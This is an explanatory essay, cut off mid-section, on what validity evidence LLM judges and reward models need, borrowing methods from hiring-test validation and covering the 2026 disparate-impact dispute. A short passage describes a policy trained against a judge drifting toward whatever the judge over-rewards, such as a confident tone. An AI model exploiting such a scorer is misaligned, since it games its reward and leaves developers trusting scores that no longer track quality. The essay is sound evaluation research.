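# What validity evidence should be required of LLM judges and reward models

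## What are LLM judges and reward models, and what does it mean for one to be valid?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, label or compare the outputs of AI systems. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, usually after learning from human preferences, and developers use these scores to train a second model to write higher-scoring answers. LLM judges and reward models now do much of the evaluation in AI development that people used to do by reading answers one at a time, which is slow and expensive.

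Scores from LLM judges and reward models help decide which model tops a leaderboard, which version a company releases and which habits a model picks up in training. Psychologists who build tests use the word "validity" for the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of scores. An employer who rejects applicants because of a hiring test may have to show that the test is related to the job. It is much less settled what a developer should have to show about a judge or a reward model.

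### How a judge works

Most judges are ordinary chat models given instructions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential early example, the prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The model must compare two assistants' answers to a user's question, weighing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must not favour an answer for its length or for coming first. It writes a short explanation, then prints A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

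A pairwise judge compares two answers, a pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe the other parts that a developer can vary. The prompt has to name the criteria, and it may include a reference answer. Many prompts also contain a rubric, a written description of what an answer must do to earn each score. Some developers pool the verdicts of several models, called a jury, or involve a person in the judging.

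These choices are part of the instrument. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers had prompted judges to rate the "fluency" of summaries in SummEval, a benchmark with human ratings. The human raters had a definition of fluency and a 1–5 scale, and they compared five summaries at a time. One paper gave its judge a different definition and a 1–3 scale. Another kept the definition but had the judge score summaries one at a time, on scales of 1–5 and 1–100. The third gave no definition and asked for either a score out of 10 or a choice between two summaries. All three papers called what they measured fluency, but evidence about one of these judges does not automatically apply to another, even if the underlying model is the same.

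### How a reward model works

A reward model gets its standard from examples instead of instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled to show which answer is preferred. The labels may come from hired annotators, experts, another AI system or an automatic checker. The developers then replace a language model's usual output with a single number and train the model until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

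The usual link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2.0 and 0.5 to two answers to a question about mixing painkillers with blood-pressure tablets. The difference is 1.5, so the model's predicted probability that an annotator will prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator preferred the first answer, the penalty is 0.20 and little changes. If the annotator preferred the second, the penalty is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. *From Approximation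 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself, whereas a judge's 8 out of 10 is at least based on a rubric. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the preference data also don't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

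According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a reward model's score represents whatever aspects of the answers the annotators were using, on the kinds of answers they happened to see. If they favored long and reassuring answers, the score will partly reflect length and reassurance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, treats its reward model's score as a "proxy metric" for quality. Nvidia trained that reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model, with only one pass through a set of human preference pairs because longer training gave worse results.

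In practice the two instruments overlap. Developers use judges to label the pairs used to train reward models, and sometimes use a judge's score directly as the reward.

### One judge, three uses

Developers use these scores in many ways. A research team ranks rival models by average score. A company scores a new version of its model before release and holds it back if it scores lower than the old one. Someone assembling training data throws out the low-scoring examples. In best-of-N, a system generates N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle may repeat thousands of times.

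Suppose a company is building an assistant for health questions. It prompts an LLM judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and usefulness to the person asking. The company ranks two candidate models by their average scores over 1,000 questions. It then has the higher-scoring model write four answers to every question and shows the user the one with the top score. Finally, it uses the score as the reward to train its next model.

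No one can say whether the judge is valid until the company says what it will use the scores for. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick wrote that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and to any action people base on it, and "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". He had worked out this view in the 1970s and 1980s, building on Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 (a construct is the quality a score should reflect, here accuracy and usefulness). Michael Kane then recast validation as testing an argument that runs from a score to a conclusion. The company must make three such arguments, and each can fail on its own.

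If a judge's score for each answer differs from the answer's true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, it can still detect that one model is half a point better than another on average. Over 1,000 questions the errors mostly cancel, and the difference between the two models' average scores has a standard error of about 0.09 points, so the judge ranks the models reliably. But if the same judge scores two answers to one question, and one is half a point better, it will score the better one higher only about 57% of the time, which makes it a poor tool for choosing between answers.

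A judge can also be good at choosing among one model's answers but bad at ranking models. If a precise judge adds a point to everything the weaker of two models writes, because that model uses bulleted lists and the judge scores them higher, the weaker model can win the ranking. Averaging over more questions won't remove the extra point. But when the judge chooses among four answers from that model, all four get the same extra point, so it still picks the best one.

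Real judges show the first of these patterns. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when it had to pick the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have brought. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, because some prompts drew weaker answers from every model and both sets of scores reflected that. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and ties were common. In Landesberg's example of a tie, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score,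 the user gets an answer with an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. The study's reference scores are only stand-ins for quality, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but it is harder to explain away how much worse the judge did at picking answers than its overall correlation suggested. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right check when the aim is to compare whole models.

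Training requires more of the judge than ranking or picking does, because it changes the answers. If the judge gives an extra half point for a confident tone, the policy will drift towards that tone and eventually write answers unlike any that people used to check the judge. Evidence about the old answers may not hold for the new ones. Landesberg ran no training experiments and extends the result to training only by analogy.

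People usually validate judges with little regard for how they will be used. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that the typical check is whether a judge agrees with human judgments. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people work with judges and found that the last step is usually a correlation with a reference measure the user chooses. They count this as one aspect of validity and propose 45 questions for users, including what the evaluation is for, what the criteria miss and what harm a wrong result could do. They point out that the stakes are far higher for a summarising tool in healthcare than for a similar tool that generates book reviews for an online forum, so the criteria for the two will differ.

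Some testing specialists think Messick's definition of validity covers too much. Gregory Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it, and that confusing them has held back both theory and practice. The distinction matters because the health judge might reliably give 8s to accurate answers and its score might still make a bad reward. Cizek would say that the score's meaning has support but its use as a reward does not, while Messick would say that the score is valid for one purpose but not the other. Whichever terms it uses, the company should provide evidence for both the score's meaning and its use.

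### Reliable and still invalid

Reliability, a narrower idea than validity, is how consistent scores stay when something irrelevant changes, such as the occasion, the rater or the wording of the prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) link reliability to random error and validity to systematic error, which recurs in the same way every time.

A judge can be perfectly reliable and still prefer the wrong answer. For example, a health judge might in effect award one point for every 30 words, up to ten points. A parent asks how much medicine to give a toddler. One answer runs to 270 words and gets the dose wrong, while another gives the right dose in 90 words. The judge scores them 9 and 3, and the scores stay the same if we rerun it the next day or reword its instructions. Averaging over repeated runs would not help, because there is no random error to remove.

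Milder versions of that judge exist. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Irrelevant edits changed only the wording or layout, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Relevant edits changed the claim itself enough that the verdict should have changed too, for example from saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin to saying that it improves performance in all basins. Human annotators, not models, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges' cut-offs set so that irrelevant edits rarely affected them, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits and changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Some of the missed edits may have shifted a judge's underlying score without moving it past the cut-off, and the study covers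 only one construct. Still, these judges would have passed a test of stability alone. Chen and colleagues also prove that a judge's stability under irrelevant edits puts no limit on how badly it responds to relevant ones.

Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong, and the word-counting judge has both faults. It leaves out most of what the company cares about, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, and its scores depend on something irrelevant, length, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. A better judge could have milder versions of the same faults. Its rubric might omit whether an answer sends someone with chest pain to hospital, while a warm tone might raise its scores. Whether the effect of tone is a fault depends on the construct. Warmth has no bearing on accuracy, but a company that wants answers to be comforting as well as correct might count it as part of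 quality. The company has to decide whether warmth counts before anyone can call the judge biased for rewarding it.

### The comparison with hiring

Messick applied these principles to more than exams, including the quality of artistic products, so it is reasonable to apply them to a chatbot's answers. Hiring is the closest parallel. The answer, or the model that wrote it, is the applicant, and the judge is the test. Job performance is how good the answer proves to be later, when a doctor has checked it or a patient has acted on it. Psychologists check test scores against an outcome like this, which they call the criterion. Ranking two models is like choosing between two applicants for a long-term job, and best-of-four is like choosing among four applicants for a single task.

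The parallel with hiring is imperfect, sometimes to the developer's advantage. An employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have done, while the health company can send rejected answers to a doctor at any time. It can also have the judge score the same answer a hundred times, whereas an applicant who retakes a test may be tired or remember the questions. But for many answers, nobody records a later outcome, so the criterion is often just another rating. Applicants also have legal rights that answers lack, although the people who rely on the answers have plenty at stake.

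The comparison with hiring tests is weakest when a judge or reward model is used in training. Developers can take a model that scores well, make thousands of small adjustments to raise its score, and then keep using the same judge or reward model to evaluate it. Job applicants study for tests, and some bluff, but employers don't adjust them in this way.

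## What must be shown before a hiring test is used?

Two documents set out most of what an American employer should do to validate a hiring test. Four federal agencies adopted the first, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in 1978 to help decide when a test breaks discrimination law. The second is the professional standard, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) revised in 2018 to match the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The Guidelines and the Principles largely agree on how to validate a test, but they differ on when an employer has to do it.

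### A validation project from start to finish

Suppose a hospital group is hiring nurses to answer callers' health questions by phone, roughly the job of the AI assistant described earlier. Several hundred nurses apply each year, and the group wants a test to help it choose.

The psychologist in charge begins with a job analysis, a systematic study of what the workers do and what they need in order to do it. She listens to calls, interviews experienced nurses and lists the tasks. The nurses rate each task for how often it comes up and how much harm results from doing it badly, then link it to the knowledge, skills and abilities it requires. Perhaps the most important task is recognising callers who need an ambulance, although only one call in fifty involves it. The test should then cover emergencies more heavily than a random sample of calls would. She leaves out the hospital's record-keeping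 software because new nurses learn it in their first week, and the test should cover only what they need on the day they start.

In *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, the industrial psychologist Nancy Tippins explained SIOP's position to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in 2023. She said that the Guidelines call for a job analysis to justify the measure of job performance, while the Principles also want employers to use the analysis to decide what to test. In her view, a correlation between test scores and performance is not enough to show that a test is relevant to a job, and the job analysis helps explain why the two are correlated. A test of job knowledge requires a detailed analysis of that knowledge, but an employer needs little analysis to justify using absenteeism as a measure of performance.

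Next the psychologist chooses a test made up of 40 short recorded calls. After each one, the applicant picks how urgently the caller needs care and what to say next. She also needs a criterion to check the scores against, so she asks doctors who don't know the scores to listen to a sample of each nurse's real calls and rate how safe and clear the advice was. Calls handled per hour would be easy to collect, but nurses can raise that number by cutting callers short. Supervisors' ratings cover more of the job than call counts do, but a supervisor who has seen the test scores may base the ratings on them.

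She can collect the data in two ways. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, the hospital hires without looking at the scores, and the doctors rate the new nurses' calls a year later. A concurrent study is quicker, because she tests nurses who already work on the phones and compares their scores with ratings of their recent calls. But those nurses have had practice, and some of the worst have probably left, so they may not resemble the applicants. Tippins raises the same concern about hiring software trained on data about current employees. If applicants differ from those employees, the software may work for only some of them.

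The psychologist should also decide in advance how many nurses she needs. If the true correlation between scores and ratings is 0.25, she needs about 125 nurses for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If she tests only 40, an observed correlation of 0.25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.52, so the test might be useless or very good.

Suppose she tests 200 nurses and finds a correlation of 0.25. If scores and ratings are both normally distributed, about 58% of nurses in the top half on the test will also be in the top half for safe and clear advice, compared with 42% of the rest. Psychologists disagree about how large these correlations usually are and how to adjust them. If she used the same nurses to choose which questions to keep, she has to check the shortened test on other nurses, because it will tend to look better on the people she used to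 build it. Developers of machine-learning tests often report average prediction errors instead of correlations, which, as Tippins points out, makes it hard to compare their tests with older ones.

Then she checks for fairness, a word psychologists use in several senses. One is equal outcomes, where groups have the same pass rates or average scores. According to Tippins, testing professionals reject this as a definition of fairness but treat a gap as a reason to look for its cause. Fairness can also mean equitable treatment, which an applicant might not get if a slow internet connection cuts into her time on the recorded calls. Or it can mean that everyone has the same chance to show the ability being tested. A nurse with a stammer may be excellent at spotting emergencies, so an interview tool should not mark her down for how she speaks unless the employer can show that it matters for the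 job.

The last sense is freedom from bias, which includes whether scores predict performance equally well for different groups. Suppose nurses who trained abroad score five points lower than other nurses who do the job just as well, perhaps because the recorded callers use a lot of slang. If the hospital uses one formula to predict everyone's performance, it will expect the nurses who trained abroad to do worse than they do. Psychologists usually check for this by fitting a line relating test scores to performance in each group and comparing the slopes and intercepts. Tippins said in 2023 that researchers had done little work on how to do this check for complex algorithms.

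The employer has to put all of this in a report. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to the Guidelines, counts 34 items of documentation that they list as essential for a study comparing scores with job performance. The employer has to describe each criterion and how it collected the data, give averages and spreads for the scores, and disclose any statistical adjustments. For AI-based tests, employment testing professionals also want a record of how the developer chose the algorithm and built the model. The record should be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the computations.

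The work continues after the hospital starts using the test. Employers have traditionally updated tests when the job or the applicants change, or when the answers seem to have leaked. If the phone line starts taking calls about children, for example, the psychologist may need to repeat much of the study. AI-based tests add a difficulty, because the vendor can update the algorithm whenever new data arrive. Two applicants for the same job may then get scores from different versions, and each version needs its own evidence.

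### Kinds of evidence

The hospital's main study compares test scores with job performance. The Guidelines call this a criterion-related validity study and recognise two other kinds. A content study shows that the test is a representative sample of important parts of the job. A construct study shows that the test measures some characteristic, such as judgment under pressure, and that the characteristic matters for doing the job well.

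Content evidence works best when the test resembles the work. The hospital could ask experienced nurses to check that the 40 recorded calls cover the tasks in the job analysis and give emergencies the right weight. It could do this before hiring anyone and without a large sample. But this would show only that the test covers the right material, and the scoring could still be poor. Under the Guidelines, content evidence alone also isn't enough for tests of broad traits such as intelligence or personality, because experts can't tell from the questions whether someone has such a trait.

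The Principles treat validity as a single idea, as Messick did, and describe different sources of evidence for it. These include the test's content and how its scores relate to other variables, such as job performance and scores on other tests. Scores on the recorded calls should correlate with scores on another good test of clinical judgment, and less strongly with typing speed. A strong correlation with typing speed would suggest that the time limit is too tight.

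Internal structure is about whether the parts of a test fit together as the developer intended. Suppose the hospital reports one score for judging urgency and another for communication. Answers to the urgency questions should then correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the communication questions. If every question correlates equally with every other, the hospital has no good reason to report two scores.

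Evidence about response processes concerns how people arrive at their answers. The psychologist could ask some applicants to think aloud as they take the test. If many say they always choose the most cautious option, a high score may reflect that strategy more than clinical judgment. When people score the answers, she can also check whether they used the rubric or just rewarded confident writing. The 2014 *Standards* also include evidence about the consequences of testing, which critics such as Cizek would rather keep separate from validity.

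An employer needs evidence for the conclusion it wants to draw, but not every kind of evidence. Tippins gives the example of a customer service test that correlates with another customer service test. The correlation shows that the two tests are related, but it doesn't show how well anyone will do the job. Similarly, a developer who shows that one LLM judge agrees with another hasn't shown how well either one judges.

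### AI-based hiring tests

Employers now use AI to score recorded interviews, games and résumés. SIOP believes these tools should meet the same standards as older tests. In 2022, its task force on the subject set out five requirements. The content and scoring should clearly relate to the job, and the scores should be fair and unbiased. Scores should be consistent, for example when someone retakes the test, and should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome. Finally, the employer or vendor should document every step so that others can verify and audit the work. In January 2023, SIOP published more detailed recommendations on how to apply the Principles to AI-based tests.

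Algorithmic hiring tests must meet the same standards as other tests, but some of the evidence is harder to get. An algorithm may use thousands of features of a video interview, such as word choices, pauses and facial movements, and nobody designed most of them to measure a particular skill. Experts can review 40 recorded calls for content or for language that some groups will misunderstand, but they can't review thousands of features this way. Vendors have therefore relied mainly on correlations with a criterion, which makes the choice of criterion especially important.

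Some vendors train an algorithm to recognise applicants who resemble a group of "good" employees, without using job performance. Tippins warns that employers should not read the scores as predictions of performance without further evidence. If the hospital's "good" nurses are those whom managers liked enough to promote, the algorithm will learn to find similar people, whatever the reason they were promoted. Reward models carry a similar risk, because an answer that annotators preferred may still be wrong.

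### Where the legal duty came from

The legal duty to validate tests grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required some workers to have a high-school education or pass a standardized intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers the consequences of a practice as well as its motive. An employer could defend a test with unequal effects by showing that it was related to job performance.

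Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. After the decision, employers had to show that a test was related to the job, but they didn't know what evidence would count. The EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission issued the Uniform Guidelines in response. Under the Guidelines, a test that has adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, and a common warning sign is a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's.

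In 1989 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win by holding, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, that workers must identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and must also bear the burden of persuading the court that the employer's justification fails. Congress moved that burden to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the statute. The worker must now first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and the argument in 2026 is largely about how much an employer must prove to meet those terms.

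The Guidelines do not require a validity study of a test that has no adverse impact, but psychologists ask for evidence either way. If the hospital hired nurses by drawing names from a hat, every applicant would have the same chance, and over many hires the selection rates of different groups would be about equal. The Guidelines would then require no study, even though the draw ignores whether a nurse can recognise a stroke. Tippins says that, from a professional perspective, validation is necessary to show that a procedure is accurate and worth using, whether or not it has adverse impact.

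The professional rule is a much better model for LLM judges. If adverse impact were the only reason to require evidence, many judges would need none. A judge that scores proofs or computer code, for example, can pick the wrong answers even if there are no groups of people for it to treat unequally.

### The dispute of 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that the Constitution forbids the government from pressuring employers to make decisions based on race, and that disparate-impact liability does this. Almost any test affects some group more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its results by race. The Office's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white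 candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII by doing so.

To avoid this problem, the Office reads Title VII as treating unequal outcomes only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer then only has to show that a test is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are "presumptively job-related". The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well. On this reading, the Guidelines demand far more validation than the law requires. The Office also objects to the cost and complexity of validation studies. It doubts that the exemption for tests without adverse impact helps much, because employers often can't tell whether they qualify until they have analysed their results by group.

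EEOC chair Andrea Lucas welcomed the opinion in the Justice Department's announcement, saying it would clarify the constitutional limits on disparate impact. Critics can point out that the Court in *Griggs* accepted that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate and still found its requirements unlawful. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the company, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, which are very close to the two requirements the Court rejected.

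The 1991 Act also makes the Office's reading harder to accept, because it puts the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, and a presumption that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to the worker. The Office answers that "necessary" has often meant "helpful" or "convenient" in American law, citing an 1819 Supreme Court case. Its opinion guides federal agencies but can't repeal the statute, overrule *Griggs* or bind a court.

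Agencies have begun to act on it. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule that removes references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations and opened a 60-day comment period. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the rule took effect on July 31 and predicts little practical effect on private employers. OPM kept its requirements that federal hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis.

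The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines too. By October it had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, but there was no sign of one by early December. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. In a June 29 vote, the EEOC rescinded a different document, its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action (DirectEmployers, 2026).

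The legal dispute is about how strongly an employer must justify a test to a court or an agency, and who has to prove what. Whether the test predicts job performance is a scientific question that a legal presumption can't answer. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the law cannot demand so much of validation studies, but it does not argue that the studies fail to detect bad tests. Psychologists also disagree about matters such as the size of typical correlations, and those disagreements would remain if the EEOC withdrew the Guidelines.

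None of these documents was written for LLM judges or reward models that grade AI outputs. Even SIOP's 2023 recommendations, the closest of them, concern AI that assesses people for jobs. Their rules therefore don't apply to a developer grading a chatbot's answers, and the reason to borrow from them is their methods. For example, the health company could do a job analysis for its assistant by asking doctors and patients what a good answer must do and which mistakes cause the most harm, then check whether its judge's rubric covers those things.

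## What should a judge's scores be checked against?

A company has to check a judge's scores against some standard, and a poor standard can make a poor judge look good. Industrial psychologists call this the criterion problem. A criterion, or standard, is deficient when it omits part of what matters, as calls handled per hour would for the phone nurses. It is contaminated when it reflects something irrelevant, such as a supervisor's knowledge of the test scores. Messick described the same two faults in tests, but people are less likely to look for them in a criterion because they treat it as the right answer.

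Contamination is most misleading when the same irrelevant factor affects both the criterion and the judge's scores. Suppose users' average ratings of health answers depend equally on accuracy and length, which are uncorrelated, and on nothing else. A judge that measures accuracy perfectly and ignores length will correlate with those ratings at 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so will a judge that only counts words. A judge that weights accuracy and length equally will correlate perfectly, so a company that chooses its judge by correlation will prefer it to the one that measures only accuracy.

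Checking a judge against deficient ratings, which leave out something important, hides the judge's failure to consider it. For example, if none of the people rating the answers considered whether someone with chest pain should go to hospital, a judge that ignores this will not score any lower when compared with them.

### Votes, experts and answer keys

Developers mostly check judges against people's votes, experts' ratings or answer keys. For example, a judge might compare two answers to a man who writes that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs an hour ago. One answer says he has probably strained a muscle and suggests a warm bath. The other tells him to call an ambulance.

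If ordinary users vote on these answers, many may prefer the first because it is comforting and they can't tell that it is dangerous. Votes are cheap to collect, and they are good evidence of whether people find answers clear and pleasant to read. But they are a deficient criterion for medical safety because most voters can't assess it, and a contaminated one because tone, length and layout influence the votes.

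Doctors would catch the mistake about the chest pain. But they may mark down advice that differs from local practice, or guess which model wrote an answer and let the guess affect their rating. They are also not the best people to say whether a frightened patient would understand the advice. And their ratings are still a substitute for evidence of what happened to the patient afterwards.

An answer key avoids most of these influences. A program can check whether an answer gives the right dose for a child's weight, but it checks only the number, so it would pass an answer that gave the correct dose of a medicine the child shouldn't take at all because of another prescription. Answer keys can suffer from contamination too. A carelessly written program might accept 7.5 millilitres but reject one and a half teaspoons, which is the same amount.

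The company can use a different criterion for each quality, such as an answer key for doses, doctors for urgency and patients for clarity, as long as it has worked out which qualities matter and how much.

### A job analysis for a judge

A job analysis for a judge starts with the decision the scores will inform. If a company wants to choose which of four answers a user sees, its criterion has to compare answers to the same question. If it is deciding whether to release a new model, it needs a criterion for the average quality of the model's answers and a minimum level for release.

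Next, doctors, patients and the staff who handle complaints go through real questions and answers and rate the mistakes they find by frequency and harm, as the nurses did with their tasks. The result might look like this:

| Quality | Weight | Source of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sends people who need urgent care to get it | 40 | Emergency doctors |
| Gets facts and doses right | 30 | Answer key where possible, otherwise doctors and pharmacists |
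| Gives the reader something useful to do next | 20 | Doctors and patients |
| Is easy to understand | 10 | Patients, who explain the advice in their own words |

The company should choose the weights carefully. An answer that misses a heart attack but is otherwise perfect would score 60 out of 100, while one that says only "call an ambulance" might score 50. The company may decide that clarity can't make up for missing an emergency, and fail any answer that misses one. It should also write down what it chose not to count, such as warmth or bullet points, so that it can later check whether they affect the criterion.

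Finally, the company has to choose the cases. If one question in fifty involves an emergency, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten emergencies. A judge that got every emergency wrong and everything else right would still agree with the doctors about 98% of the time. If the judge got nine of the ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on emergencies would run from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to be very useful.

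The company would do better to include 150 emergencies among the 500. If the judge got 135 of them right, the interval would narrow to about 84% to 94%. To estimate accuracy on ordinary traffic, the company can then weight emergencies at 2%, their share of that traffic. With 90% accuracy on emergencies and 97% on everything else, the overall figure is still about 97%, so the company should report accuracy on emergencies separately.

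### A judge that counted the wrong thing

Without this kind of analysis, a judge may measure something slightly different from what the researcher cares about. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case from Rodrigues's own research. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some trials the agents saw everything their teammates wrote, and in others they exchanged no messages. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact the output contradicted.

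The average share of facts flagged was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with them. Rodrigues took this as evidence that one agent's error was spreading to the others. But the judge had instructions to count any incompatible statement. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task specified Barcelona, the judge counted an error, even though the planner had correctly reported the discrepancy.

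Rodrigues then had three judges from different companies relabel the saved outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. Sharing messages raised the combined error rate by 0.1996. Attributed errors rose by 0.2204, while asserted errors fell by 0.0208, too little to distinguish from zero. Of 50 outputs from planners and advisors in the trials with shared messages, a majority of the judges labeled 49 as attributing the wrong city to someone else and none as asserting it.

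A more capable judge would not have solved the problem. When Rodrigues counted reported errors the way the first judge had, the new judges agreed with the first judge on 88% of the facts. More trials would not have averaged out the judge's error either. Agents that see each other's messages mention each other's mistakes more often, so the error was larger in one condition than in the other.

No person has checked the new labels yet, and the main comparison included only ten trials with shared messages. In a later set of 40 trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.0505 if two Claude judges both had to flag a fact but rose by 0.0161 if one was enough, so some errors may have spread. But under both rules, a count that included reported errors would have shown a much larger increase.

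The health company's judge could easily make the same mistake. If it looks for any dangerous statement, it may fail an answer that mentions that some websites recommend aspirin for a child's fever, even though the answer then warns the parent not to give it.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Even a well-chosen question may have no single correct answer. Whether it is safe to tell someone with a headache to wait two days may depend on whether the person is pregnant, which the question doesn't say. Or the instructions may not explain how much risk still counts as "safe". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases like these, where one rater can reasonably think that several ratings are correct. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each rater is sure of a different answer.

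Validation studies usually make each rater choose one option (a forced choice) and take the most common choice as the gold label, the verdict they treat as correct. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they find reasonable, which they call a multi-label rating. The difference matters because a forced choice loses information. Here are two imaginary groups of doctors rating one answer as safe or unsafe:

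| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "safe" is reasonable | 55% | 25% |
| Only "unsafe" is reasonable | 45% | 15% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| Forced choice, if undecided doctors split evenly | 55% safe, 45% unsafe | 55% safe, 45% unsafe |
| "Unsafe" is at least reasonable | 45% | 75% |

When raters must choose a single label, the two groups look identical, and the gold label is "safe" in both. But a company that blocks any answer at least half its doctors consider possibly unsafe should block this one based on group B's views and not group A's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal raters' underlying views unless the instructions specify what to do when several ratings seem reasonable, for example by offering a "maybe" option for those cases.

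A judge may also choose differently from people when either rating seems reasonable. It might always choose "unsafe" in these cases, while the doctors usually choose "safe". The two would then disagree on forced choices even if they accepted exactly the same ratings as reasonable. The researchers asked models to rate the fluency of summaries in both formats and estimated how often a model that had chosen the negative rating would also accept the positive one. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

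The researchers tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity and factual consistency, with nine commercial language models as judges. They ranked the judges by several measures of agreement with people, then checked how well the top-ranked judge did at a practical task, either matching people's decisions about which outputs to block or estimating how common a property was. The judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with multi-label ratings. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight models, standard validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for judging toxicity, but Claude matched people's blocking decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small, which standard validation had ranked second from the bottom.

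The 31% is the largest gap the researchers found, and it depends on how often they assumed raters would have accepted a second option. Their datasets contained only people's forced choices, so they simulated the multi-label ratings, trying a range of rates. When the assumed rate was low, their own method did only slightly better than a measure that compares the full spread of forced choices instead of just the most common one. So the problem is serious mainly for tasks where raters often find more than one option acceptable.

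A company can reduce the problem quite cheaply. It can add a "maybe" option, or tell doctors to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. If it already has thousands of forced choices, it can collect both forced-choice and multi-label ratings for a small subset and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as multi-label ratings for every item. However, raters may take longer when asked to consider every reasonable option, and the method doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a factuality rating from 1 to 100.

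### Labels that surface features can predict

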